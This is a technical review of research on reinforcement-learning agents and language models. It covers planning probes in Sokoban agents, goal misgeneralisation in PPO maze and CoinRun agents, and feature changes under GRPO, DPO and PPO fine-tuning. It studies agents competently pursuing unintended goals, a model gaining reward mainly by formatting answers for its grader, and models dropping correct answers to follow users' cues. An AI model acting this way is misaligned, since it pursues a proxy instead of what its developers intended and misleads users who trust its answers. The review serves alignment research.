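If an agent has a plan, reading it should help an observer predict what the agent will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this in Sokoban with four kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker both plan with an explicit model of the game, but MuZero follows a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use its model. The paper describes the DRC as an implicit planner and the fourth agent, "IMPALA", as a non-planner.

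A separate network was trained to predict each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. With 50,000 steps of examples, it predicted MuZero's actions with 40% accuracy from the current state and action alone, and 87% when it also received MuZero's plan. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. The internal activations of the DRC and "IMPALA" agents helped only moderately.

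The last two of the four agents use the same algorithm, although all four are named as if their algorithms differed. Chung and colleagues trained the DRC with its original recipe, which uses the IMPALA algorithm. Their "IMPALA" agent combines the same algorithm with the large IMPALA network, without its recurrent part. Comparing these two agents therefore compares their architectures, along with whatever settings differed between the original recipes.

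Chung and colleagues also assumed that the "IMPALA" agent was "non-planning". They chose the label because most agents of this type do poorly at tasks that require planning, but they did not look for plans inside the network. The large IMPALA network is a residual network, like the one in which Bush and colleagues later found signs of planning. The two networks differ in design and training length, so the "IMPALA" agent may or may not have planned, but its algorithm and lack of memory are no longer good reasons to rule out planning.

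The DRC may have had a plan even though its activations improved the predictions only modestly. Chung and colleagues gave the predictor the DRC's raw activations, which it had to learn to decode, whereas MuZero's plan was already a readable sequence of states and actions. They also trained each agent for only 25 million steps. In the replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, the benefit of thinking time was still growing at that point and became strong by about 70 million steps, so the DRC may have only partly learned to plan.

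How predictable an agent is also depends on which behaviour an observer wants to predict. The researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of the DRC and "IMPALA" agents did not help predict this, probably because the colour had no effect on reward and the networks could ignore it.

Running an agent in a simulation is another way to predict its actions when we can't read its plans. Chung and colleagues trained a model of the game and let the DRC and IMPALA agents play five steps ahead in it. The simulations predicted these agents' actions better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans predicted theirs. However, the model was almost perfect. When the researchers made it less accurate, the simulations' action predictions generally worsened more than those based on explicit plans.

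### What the evidence covers

The table lists the evidence for planning in agents without an explicit planner. DRC(1,9) has one layer and nine ticks, and DRC(9,1) has nine layers and one tick.

| Study | Algorithm | Network | Task | Evidence for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues; Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | IMPALA | DRC | Sokoban | Moderate: behaviour only, mainly gains from thinking time |
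| Bush and colleagues | IMPALA | DRC(3,3) | Sokoban | Strong: probes, plans that improve, successful edits |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | IMPALA | DRC(3,3), five seeds | Sokoban | Strongest: much of the mechanism, with edits to test it |
| Bush and colleagues | IMPALA | DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) | Sokoban | Fairly strong: the same tests, one agent of each kind |
| Bush and colleagues | IMPALA | Residual network | Sokoban | Moderate: probes and edits, preliminary |
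| Bush and colleagues | IMPALA | DRC(3,3) | Mini PacMan | Weak: probes only |
| Chung and colleagues | IMPALA | IMPALA network | Sokoban | Untested: activations help somewhat to predict actions |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | PPO with an added position objective | Recurrent network | ForageWorld | Weak: decoding and behaviour |

The table shows that an actor-critic algorithm with no planner can produce a network that plans. This doesn't require the exact design of DRC(3,3) or one exact training setup. For example, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues penalized each step ten times as heavily as Guez and colleagues did, but thinking time helped their agent by almost the same amount.

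All the strong evidence of planning comes from agents trained with IMPALA on Sokoban, a game that researchers chose because it requires planning and its grid makes plans easy to find. The PPO agent had a different task and a different kind of network, and it went through less demanding tests. The last column of the table therefore partly reflects how thoroughly researchers have looked for planning, so we can't conclude that IMPALA is better than PPO at producing planners.

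None of these studies looks for plans inside a Sokoban agent trained with PPO or with a value-based method such as DQN. Guez and colleagues mention that the DRC also trains well with A3C, but they show no A3C results. A3C is another actor-critic method, so even a full analysis of an A3C agent would not show whether agents trained with value-based methods form plans.

PPO's update is so close to IMPALA's that a DRC trained with PPO would probably learn to plan in Sokoban too, if it learned to play equally well. The result with DQN is harder to guess. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the path channels behave a little like action values, since they rate the possible pushes from each square, and this structure might suit a network trained to predict action values. But a single random push during DQN's exploration can ruin a Sokoban level, so the agent might never become good enough to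 need long plans.

Researchers could test the algorithm's effect fairly simply by training the same DRC on the same levels with IMPALA, PPO and a value-based method, using several seeds for each, and comparing copies of the agents that solve the same share of levels. Bush and colleagues' probes and handmade levels would work on all three without much change. If only some of the agents took the long route after an edit, the algorithm would be the likely reason, though the replay buffer and the exploration method would still need separate tests.

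## Goals learned by agents trained with one algorithm

Most of the evidence about the goals agents learn comes from PPO, whereas most of the evidence about planning in model-free agents comes from IMPALA. Researchers use "goal" in two senses. In the more common sense, they infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In the other, a goal is something the agent represents internally, so researchers look for activations that represent it and check whether changing them changes where the agent goes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines an agent's goal by the task its behaviour succeeds at, whether or not the agent represents that goal internally.

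Langosco and colleagues turned the behavioural meaning of a goal into a calculation that compares whether an agent's path is better explained by its heading for one of many possible goals or by its following a fixed table of reactions to whatever lay in front of it. If a goal explains the path better but the agent earns little reward, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, a path that led straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. Both paths were scripted, and the calculation is impractical in larger environments. For trained agents, the researchers proposed a goal that would explain the behaviour and tested the agent in new levels.

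### Coins, cheese and keys

The standard examples of goal misgeneralisation come from Langosco's PPO agents, which used the IMPALA network, in four modified ProcGen games.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top-right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the corner |
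| Maze with a line | A yellow line is anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key |

In the last game, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests, so the extra keys are useless.

The reward was correct in all four games, but the training levels gave the agent little or no reason to learn the intended goal instead of a substitute. In CoinRun, the problem mostly went away when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. Agents trained without such levels still collected misplaced coins slightly more often than they would have if the coins had been invisible, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

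This problem also occurs with algorithms other than PPO. Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result with ten seeds of V-MPO, another on-policy actor-critic method, and their agents scored about the same whether or not the coin was visible. They also added a recurrent layer to the network, so comparing their agents with the PPO agents doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The problem can occur without RL too. When they prompted the language model Gopher with ten examples of algebra problems with two unknowns each, it learned to ask at least one question before answering. It replied "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

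### Changing the goal without changing the algorithm

A high score doesn't determine an agent's goal, because agents with different goals can score almost equally well. Suppose the best possible return in each maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this argument. The argument doesn't depend on the update rule, so it applies to DQN as well as PPO. When the reward allows either goal, which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as the network, the algorithm and chance.

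They propose selecting training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has almost no regret on average, but it has high regret in the few mazes where the cheese is not where the agent goes. A training method that selects high-regret levels will therefore train the agent on those mazes more often.

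The experiments kept PPO and an IMPALA-style network and varied only how the training levels were chosen. With random sampling, agents learned to go for the cheese only when about 10% of the levels placed it away from the corner, while 1% was enough with regret-based selection. But this result depended on good estimates of regret. In a keys-and-chests game, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling. It estimated the best possible score in a level from the highest score seen so far, and agents rarely reach a high score by luck when chests are scarce.

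The length of training episodes can also change what an agent pursues. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO to train agents in a grid world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer tests even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected apples instead.

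These studies show that an agent's training data can change its goal while the update rule stays the same.

### Goals in the maze network's activations

Mini and colleagues studied the internals of one of Langosco's maze agents, which was trained with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They first looked at its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes diverge, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter for an optimal agent, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to draw this agent towards it. Whether the agent pursues the cheese or the corner therefore depends on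 the maze.

Eleven channels in one layer of the network track the cheese, and each is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that correspond to positions in the maze. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, in any of these channels, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

This control was only partial. With all 11 channels edited in mazes without cheese, the agent typically had about a 0.7 probability of taking its next step towards the chosen square. At that rate, it would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were also harder to target.

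In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's full pattern of activations in a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

Mini and colleagues call these activations goal representations, but the activations may encode only where the cheese is. They found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, as we would expect if the channels were part of the agent's perception. Making the agent perceive cheese somewhere would draw it there if it already tends to approach cheese, but would not show where that tendency is stored. The corner vector may be closer to a motivation, since no object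 marks the corner. However, the researchers computed it by opening a path to a higher corner, so it may also encode the layout of the maze.

A control for the channel-swapping experiment gives modest evidence that the 11 channels track the cheese's location. Replacing their activations with those from another maze changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26% on average if the other maze's cheese was in a random location and by 0.88% if it was in the same location. For 11 channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's location therefore mattered only for the original 11 channels, but the effect was smaller than the researchers expected.

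They examined the activations of only this one network. They also checked the behaviour of 12 others, trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, and found that distance had mostly similar effects. All of these networks were trained with PPO, so these results can't show whether a value-based agent would develop similar channels.

### Goals across 298 training histories

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied many more agents, but only through their behaviour. They trained 298 PPO agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross. Others learned one goal for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. For 190 of the agents, the training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

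The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a training goal, and tested all 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes each.

To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding pairs that were close to a tie, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

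Training didn't require the agents to choose so consistently, but their consistency doesn't show that they contain a ranking of goals. An agent that headed for whatever looked most like its training goal would also choose consistently.

Three patterns stood out among the 108 agents trained without distractors:

- Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.
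- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
- When two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second goal. After training on a red diamond, an agent trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

As a result, reversing the order of two goals could change an agent's final preferences if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference otherwise.

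### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It summarises what an agent has learned in ten numbers, $w$, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. The model works as follows:

1. A list $\phi$ describes each object by its features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. There are four colours and six shapes, so a red cross has two 1s and eight 0s.
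2. The object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ is the same for every agent. It sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
3. The probability that the agent goes to an object when it is the only one in the maze is $p = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With two objects, their values compete with each other and with the option of reaching neither.
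4. Each stage of training changes $w$ by gradient ascent on $p + \tau h(p)$. Here $h$ is the entropy of the choice, and $\tau$ controls how far the agent falls short of always reaching its goal.
5. The next stage starts from the $w$ that the previous one produced.

Without a distractor, the gradient in step 4 is

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

It becomes zero when $v = 1/\tau$, so training raises the goal's value to a fixed limit and then stops. An outer loop adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$ (57 numbers in all) to fit all the agents' choices.

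A simplified example shows how this produces the three patterns. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5, shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, features don't affect one another, and all values start at zero.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds the 1.0 needed to reach the ceiling, with two thirds going to the cross shape and one third to red. Red ends up with a higher value than either stage alone would give it, and the cross shape ends up with a lower value than if the agent had trained on the red cross from the start. The diamond's value doesn't change because no diamond appears in the second stage.

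The full model predicts the real agents fairly well. Its average error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that uses only the last stage of training and 0.368 for a model that assigns every outcome the same probability. Fitting separate scores to every agent and object, which requires seeing the agents' choices first, gave an error of 0.092. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

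A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. The data strongly support the claim that early training matters, but the order of training explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

### Does the model assume a policy gradient?

The model's form is more general than its name, which suggests policy-gradient learners in particular. The factor $1 - \tau v$ equals $\tau(1/\tau - v)$, which is $\tau$ times the gap between a target value, $1/\tau$, and the current value, $v$. The update therefore reduces a prediction error, much as value learning does. A simple learner that fitted the goal's value to the same target would change $w$ in the same direction and stop at the same point, differing only in speed. Brown and Young note a strong resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which animals learn from the difference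 between expected and actual reward.

The model also leaves out most of what distinguishes PPO, including clipping, the critic and how it collects data. The model's success with PPO agents is therefore not evidence that a policy gradient caused the three patterns. It also isn't evidence that the model would fit DQN agents, because $S$ and $\tau$ might be quite different for them.

Distractors could help distinguish the two kinds of learning. Under the model's policy gradient, making the goal more likely also makes the distractor less likely, so training can push the distractor's value below zero even though it carries no penalty. A learner that fitted each object's value to its own reward would move the distractor's value to zero and keep it there. If this difference carries over to real networks, PPO agents should avoid objects that resemble the distractor, while DQN agents should mostly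 ignore them. This prediction is rough because DQN predicts the values of actions, not objects.

### Another seed, another goal

Brown and Young trained one agent for each training history. Chance has fairly little effect on their averages over many histories, but any single agent might have turned out differently with another seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how large the effect of the seed can be. They revisited Langosco's experiment, in which an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line then chose a yellow gem over a red line. They kept the algorithm and network, simplified the maze, and trained over 1,000 agents.

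The researchers first found that the original test was unfair, because shrinking the image to the size the agent sees made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to fix this and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

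This happens because computers store images in separate colour channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent can therefore learn to find the object through either one. If it relies on the green channel rather than the red, it will treat a green line as its goal. With plain black backgrounds, agents were about evenly split between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over the red line, so the colour channel matters a lot but does not fully explain their choices.

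The apparent preference for colour over shape was thus partly an accident of which channel each agent learned to use. This reliance on particular channels also helps explain why Brown and Young found that shape mattered more. Their red, green and blue objects each appeared in a single channel, and they used larger pictures and a different network. Both groups used PPO, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone whether an agent will generalise by colour or by shape.

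Rare seeds can produce stranger agents. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. (The seed changed the training levels as well as the network's initial weights, so either could be responsible.)

This variation makes it risky to compare algorithms using only a few agents. Suppose that, under each of two algorithms, an agent is equally likely to learn to prefer red or green. If a researcher trains ten agents with each algorithm, there is a 17% chance that seven or more of a given algorithm's agents will prefer red. The researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of the algorithm.

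### A test that would compare algorithms

No published experiment seems to compare goal misgeneralisation across training algorithms while keeping the task and network the same. Later work has often kept to PPO. For example, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used PPO agents in CoinRun to study whether an agent can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The agents did better with help, but when they used methods based on their internal state to decide when to ask, they asked only after mistakes had occurred. Brown and Young list DQN as future work. The off-switch experiments did compare algorithms, but they tested how agents respond to an incentive during training, not what agents pursue when the environment changes afterwards.

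Brown and Young's mazes would be a good place to start, because their PPO agents already use a standard network designed for DQN. Researchers could train DQN and PPO on the same levels, with the same discount factor and perhaps a hundred seeds each, and compare only agents that reach their training goal equally often. Otherwise, they might mistake poor navigation for a different goal.

Researchers could vary the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute, as well as testing whether each algorithm misgeneralises. If DQN agents learned the intended goal when such levels made up 1% of training, but PPO agents needed 10%, that would be a clear and useful difference.

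The replay buffer might lead DQN to learn a different goal from PPO. A PPO agent that has learned to run straight to the end of a CoinRun level rarely touches a misplaced coin, and it soon discards any experience of having done so. DQN can keep replaying the experience of reaching such a coin by accident much earlier, which might help it learn that the reward comes from the coin. But if every training coin is at the end of the level, the buffer contains no experience that distinguishes reaching the coin from reaching the end. Testing DQN agents with small buffers and Deep SARSA(n) agents would help separate the effect of the buffer from that of the value target, as in the Atari and labyrinth experiments.

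DQN chooses the action with the highest predicted value, while a PPO actor can choose actions that its critic doesn't rate highly. Langosco's CoinRun agent, for example, walked through the end wall even though its critic placed high value on reaching the wall. A DQN agent with the same predictions as that critic would probably stop at the wall. Both agents would ignore the coin, but they would have learned different wrong goals.

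Finally, researchers could repeat the channel-swapping experiment on both kinds of agent to see whether the agents represent the goal similarly. They would need a systematic way to choose channels, because Mini and colleagues picked theirs by eye. They should also look for more than the goal's position, since a network trained to predict value may encode the distance to the goal more clearly than its direction.

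## Comparisons of algorithms for training language models

The agents in the previous sections started with random weights, so training had to build all their mechanisms. Reinforcement learning for language models starts with a network that has already learned from text to do arithmetic and write in many styles, so the algorithm mostly modifies existing mechanisms. We should expect two algorithms to produce more similar networks when they train a language model than when they train a maze agent, because both algorithms start from the same trained language model.

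### How the algorithms differ

The language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, either from a model of people's preferences or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, use a single formula for all the common methods. Leaving out details such as clipping, the update is

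$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} w_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right],$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $o$ is an answer of $|o|$ tokens, and $w_t$ is a weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from a fixed dataset and every weight is 1. The other methods differ in where the answers come from and how they set the weights.

| Algorithm | Answers it learns from | What sets the weight | Critic? |
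|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fresh samples from the model | The reward compared with the critic's prediction | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Fresh samples | The reward, often minus a running average | No |
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | Several fresh samples per prompt | The reward minus the average reward of the other samples | No |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | Several fresh samples per prompt | The reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation | No |
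| DPO (direct preference optimization) | Fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer | How much the model already favours the preferred answer | No |

Suppose a model answers a question four times, and only one answer is correct and earns a reward of 1. RLOO gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33, while GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. Within any group, the two algorithms' weights are proportional. But if the correct answer earned 100 instead of 1, RLOO's weights would be 100 times as large and GRPO's would not change.

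*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) treats GRPO as a variant of PPO, and GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. Both methods usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, but PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward while GRPO puts it directly in the objective. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows different limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. It also draws more samples when a prompt's answers are all right or all wrong, because GRPO can't learn from such a group.

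DPO is the odd one out, since the model generates nothing during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer $o^+$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $o^-$, with a weight of

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-|q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+|q)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model comes to favour $o^+$. Researchers derived DPO from an RL objective, but in practice it is supervised learning on pairs.

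None of these methods is value-based, so comparing them can't show whether the difference between DQN and PPO in the labyrinth would also appear in language models.

### Tracking what RL changes

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it trained on maths problems. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, because the network encodes more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

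$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ has 1,536 numbers and $z$ has 12,288, which are called features. TopK keeps the 32 largest features and sets the rest to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then guess what a feature stands for from the text on which it is most active.

Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training one autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. They could then measure each feature's drift, the change in its average activation between the start and end of the language model's training.

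With GRPO, the changes were small and gradual. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest drift grew from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. The features that became more active mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step, and the edges of mathematical notation. The features that became less active responded more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

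This makes sense given the reward, which required the correct answer inside a special wrapper. The table shows accuracy with and without that requirement.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% |
| Before RL, with the amplified features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the model putting its answers where the grader could find them. Adding the amplified features to the starting model's activations had about the same effect as the training, so these features can cause the change. But this was a short run, and after 2,000 more steps, accuracy with answers counted in any format rose to 40.8%, which suggests that longer training also improved the model's reasoning.

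### Do different algorithms change the same features?

Du and colleagues also trained the model with REINFORCE, RLOO and a stronger configuration of GRPO, and compared the drift of all the features. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.42 and was positive for every pair. They then listed the features that changed most under GRPO and under REINFORCE, and measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.61 for suppressed features and 0.28 for amplified ones. If the lists were equally long, the two algorithms shared about three quarters of the most suppressed features and fewer than half of the most amplified.

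Du and colleagues report no comparison between runs that differ only in their seed, so their results don't establish that the algorithms suppress the same features but amplify different ones. Two GRPO runs might also have a correlation of just 0.42. The correlation also includes thousands of features that barely changed, and their order may be mostly noise.

Other results suggest explanations besides the algorithm. The REINFORCE run hardly learned the task. It raised accuracy in the required format on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 2 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by 12 after training on what seems to be the same data. A run that has barely learned the format would not be expected to amplify formatting features much. The training data also matter. The feature for arithmetic operators rose by 0.47 when GRPO trained on hard problems and by 0.81 when it trained on a mixture,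 compared with 0.16 for REINFORCE.

Adding a few worked examples to the starting model's prompt, without any training, shifted its features in a similar way to RL. The shift correlated at 0.46 with the drift from RL, and the overlap among suppressed features was 0.70. The effects of two algorithms resemble each other about as closely, so much of what they share may be a general shift towards writing out maths in a tidy format.

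The best evidence that models trained with different algorithms rely on the same mechanism comes from removing features. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that were active during arithmetic and deleted their contribution from the trained models. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 34 to 37 points in all four training setups, while deleting a set of formatting features made almost no difference. The starting model also activates the arithmetic features, but their activity fades as it writes its answer. The four trained models most likely inherited the mechanism and learned to keep it active.

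The autoencoder left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the algorithms may also differ in ways that it can't detect.

### Fresh samples or fixed pairs?

Zhang and colleagues looked for a broader difference, between algorithms that learn from the model's own fresh answers and DPO, which learns from stored pairs. They treated each attention or feed-forward block of the network as a node that sends its output to every later block. The importance of a connection is how much the loss would change without it, which they estimated as

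$$-\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\ O\rangle,$$

where $O$ is the output of the earlier block, $H$ is the input of the later one, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how improbable the model finds its own answer. "Activation intensity" is the average size of these importances, so despite its name it doesn't measure how large the activations are. Diversity is the entropy of their distribution.

Zhang and colleagues compared four publicly available models, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after this kind of training. The table uses the longest portion of each model's answers that they could analyse.

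| Model | Algorithm | Intensity, GSM8K | Entropy, GSM8K | Entropy, College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.28 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.34 |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.11 → 0.11 |

PPO and GRPO raised both intensity and entropy fairly consistently, with some exceptions when Zhang and colleagues analysed only the first few tokens. DPO did not raise intensity consistently, and its effect on entropy varied. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. A model that learns from its own answers encounters many routes to a solution, which they think forces it to use connections that supervised training left nearly idle. DPO trains on only two possibly outdated answers to each question, so this effect is weaker.

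The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Different groups trained the four models, from different starting points and on different data. Mistral's PPO training rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and Distilled-Qwen also trained on code. There is only one DPO model, so anything unusual about it could be mistaken for an effect of DPO. That model was also trained with iterative DPO, which refreshes the pairs from time to time, so it is an imperfect example of learning from fixed pairs.

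A lack of learning can't fully explain why intensity didn't rise in the DPO model. The model did learn less on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 92.2% before training and 92.0% after. But on MATH, a harder set of problems, DPO improved accuracy by 6.9 points and PPO improved Mistral's by only 3.5, yet intensity rose with PPO but not with DPO.

Zhang and colleagues tested their account by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's answers more random. At 0.6, the internal changes were larger and accuracy reached 51.2%, while at 1.0 they were smaller and accuracy levelled off at about 36.5%. Both runs learned from fresh samples, so a simple version of the theory would not predict smaller changes in the run with more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to noise in the samples at the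 higher temperature. The internal changes may also just follow from successful learning.

A direct test would compare DPO on stored pairs with DPO on pairs the current model has just generated, using the same starting model and the same questions. If training on the new pairs raised intensity as PPO does, the likely cause would be sampling from the current model.

### Six methods on the same models

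Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, removed part of this confounding by starting every method from the same models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B with PPO, GRPO, DPO and three other preference methods. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model, ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. The methods need data in different formats, so the study used variants of one dataset for all the training.

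The researchers then trained linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probes worked better after KTO and GRPO than on the starting model, about as well after PPO and SimPO, and worse after DPO and ORPO in two of the three model families. Sinha and colleagues think the probes got worse because DPO and ORPO treat the difference in probability between two answers as a classification signal. This doesn't fully explain the results, because SimPO also learns from such differences, on the same fixed pairs as DPO, and the probes worked about as well after it as before. A simple division between algorithms that learn from fresh samples and those that learn from fixed pairs doesn't fully explain them either, because GRPO and PPO both learn from fresh samples but had different effects.

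ORPO's result may not generalize, because training went badly wrong for two of the models. On a test of conversation quality, Llama's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. In those two models, ORPO also strongly suppressed a feature that Sinha and colleagues tracked, but it did not do so in SmolLM3, whose score barely fell. Probe results can't always distinguish an effect of the algorithm from damage to the model.

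If PPO leaves the representations unchanged, something about the algorithm may preserve them, or the run may hardly have changed the model at all. Measuring how much each run changed the weights or output probabilities would help distinguish these explanations. Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the models to test whether they use the preference information that the probes detect.

### Circuits that pretraining had already built

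*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives more direct evidence that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, reuses existing mechanisms. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." Models often abandon a correct answer when they see such a cue. The researchers looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

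In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their activity without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had changed, across four types of cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the first set of heads' query and output weights from the pretrained model into the post-trained one barely changed its behaviour, so post-training had not stored the bias in those weights. Most pretrained models already followed cues in plain text. Fine-tuning one on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without cues made it follow cues in chat format too.

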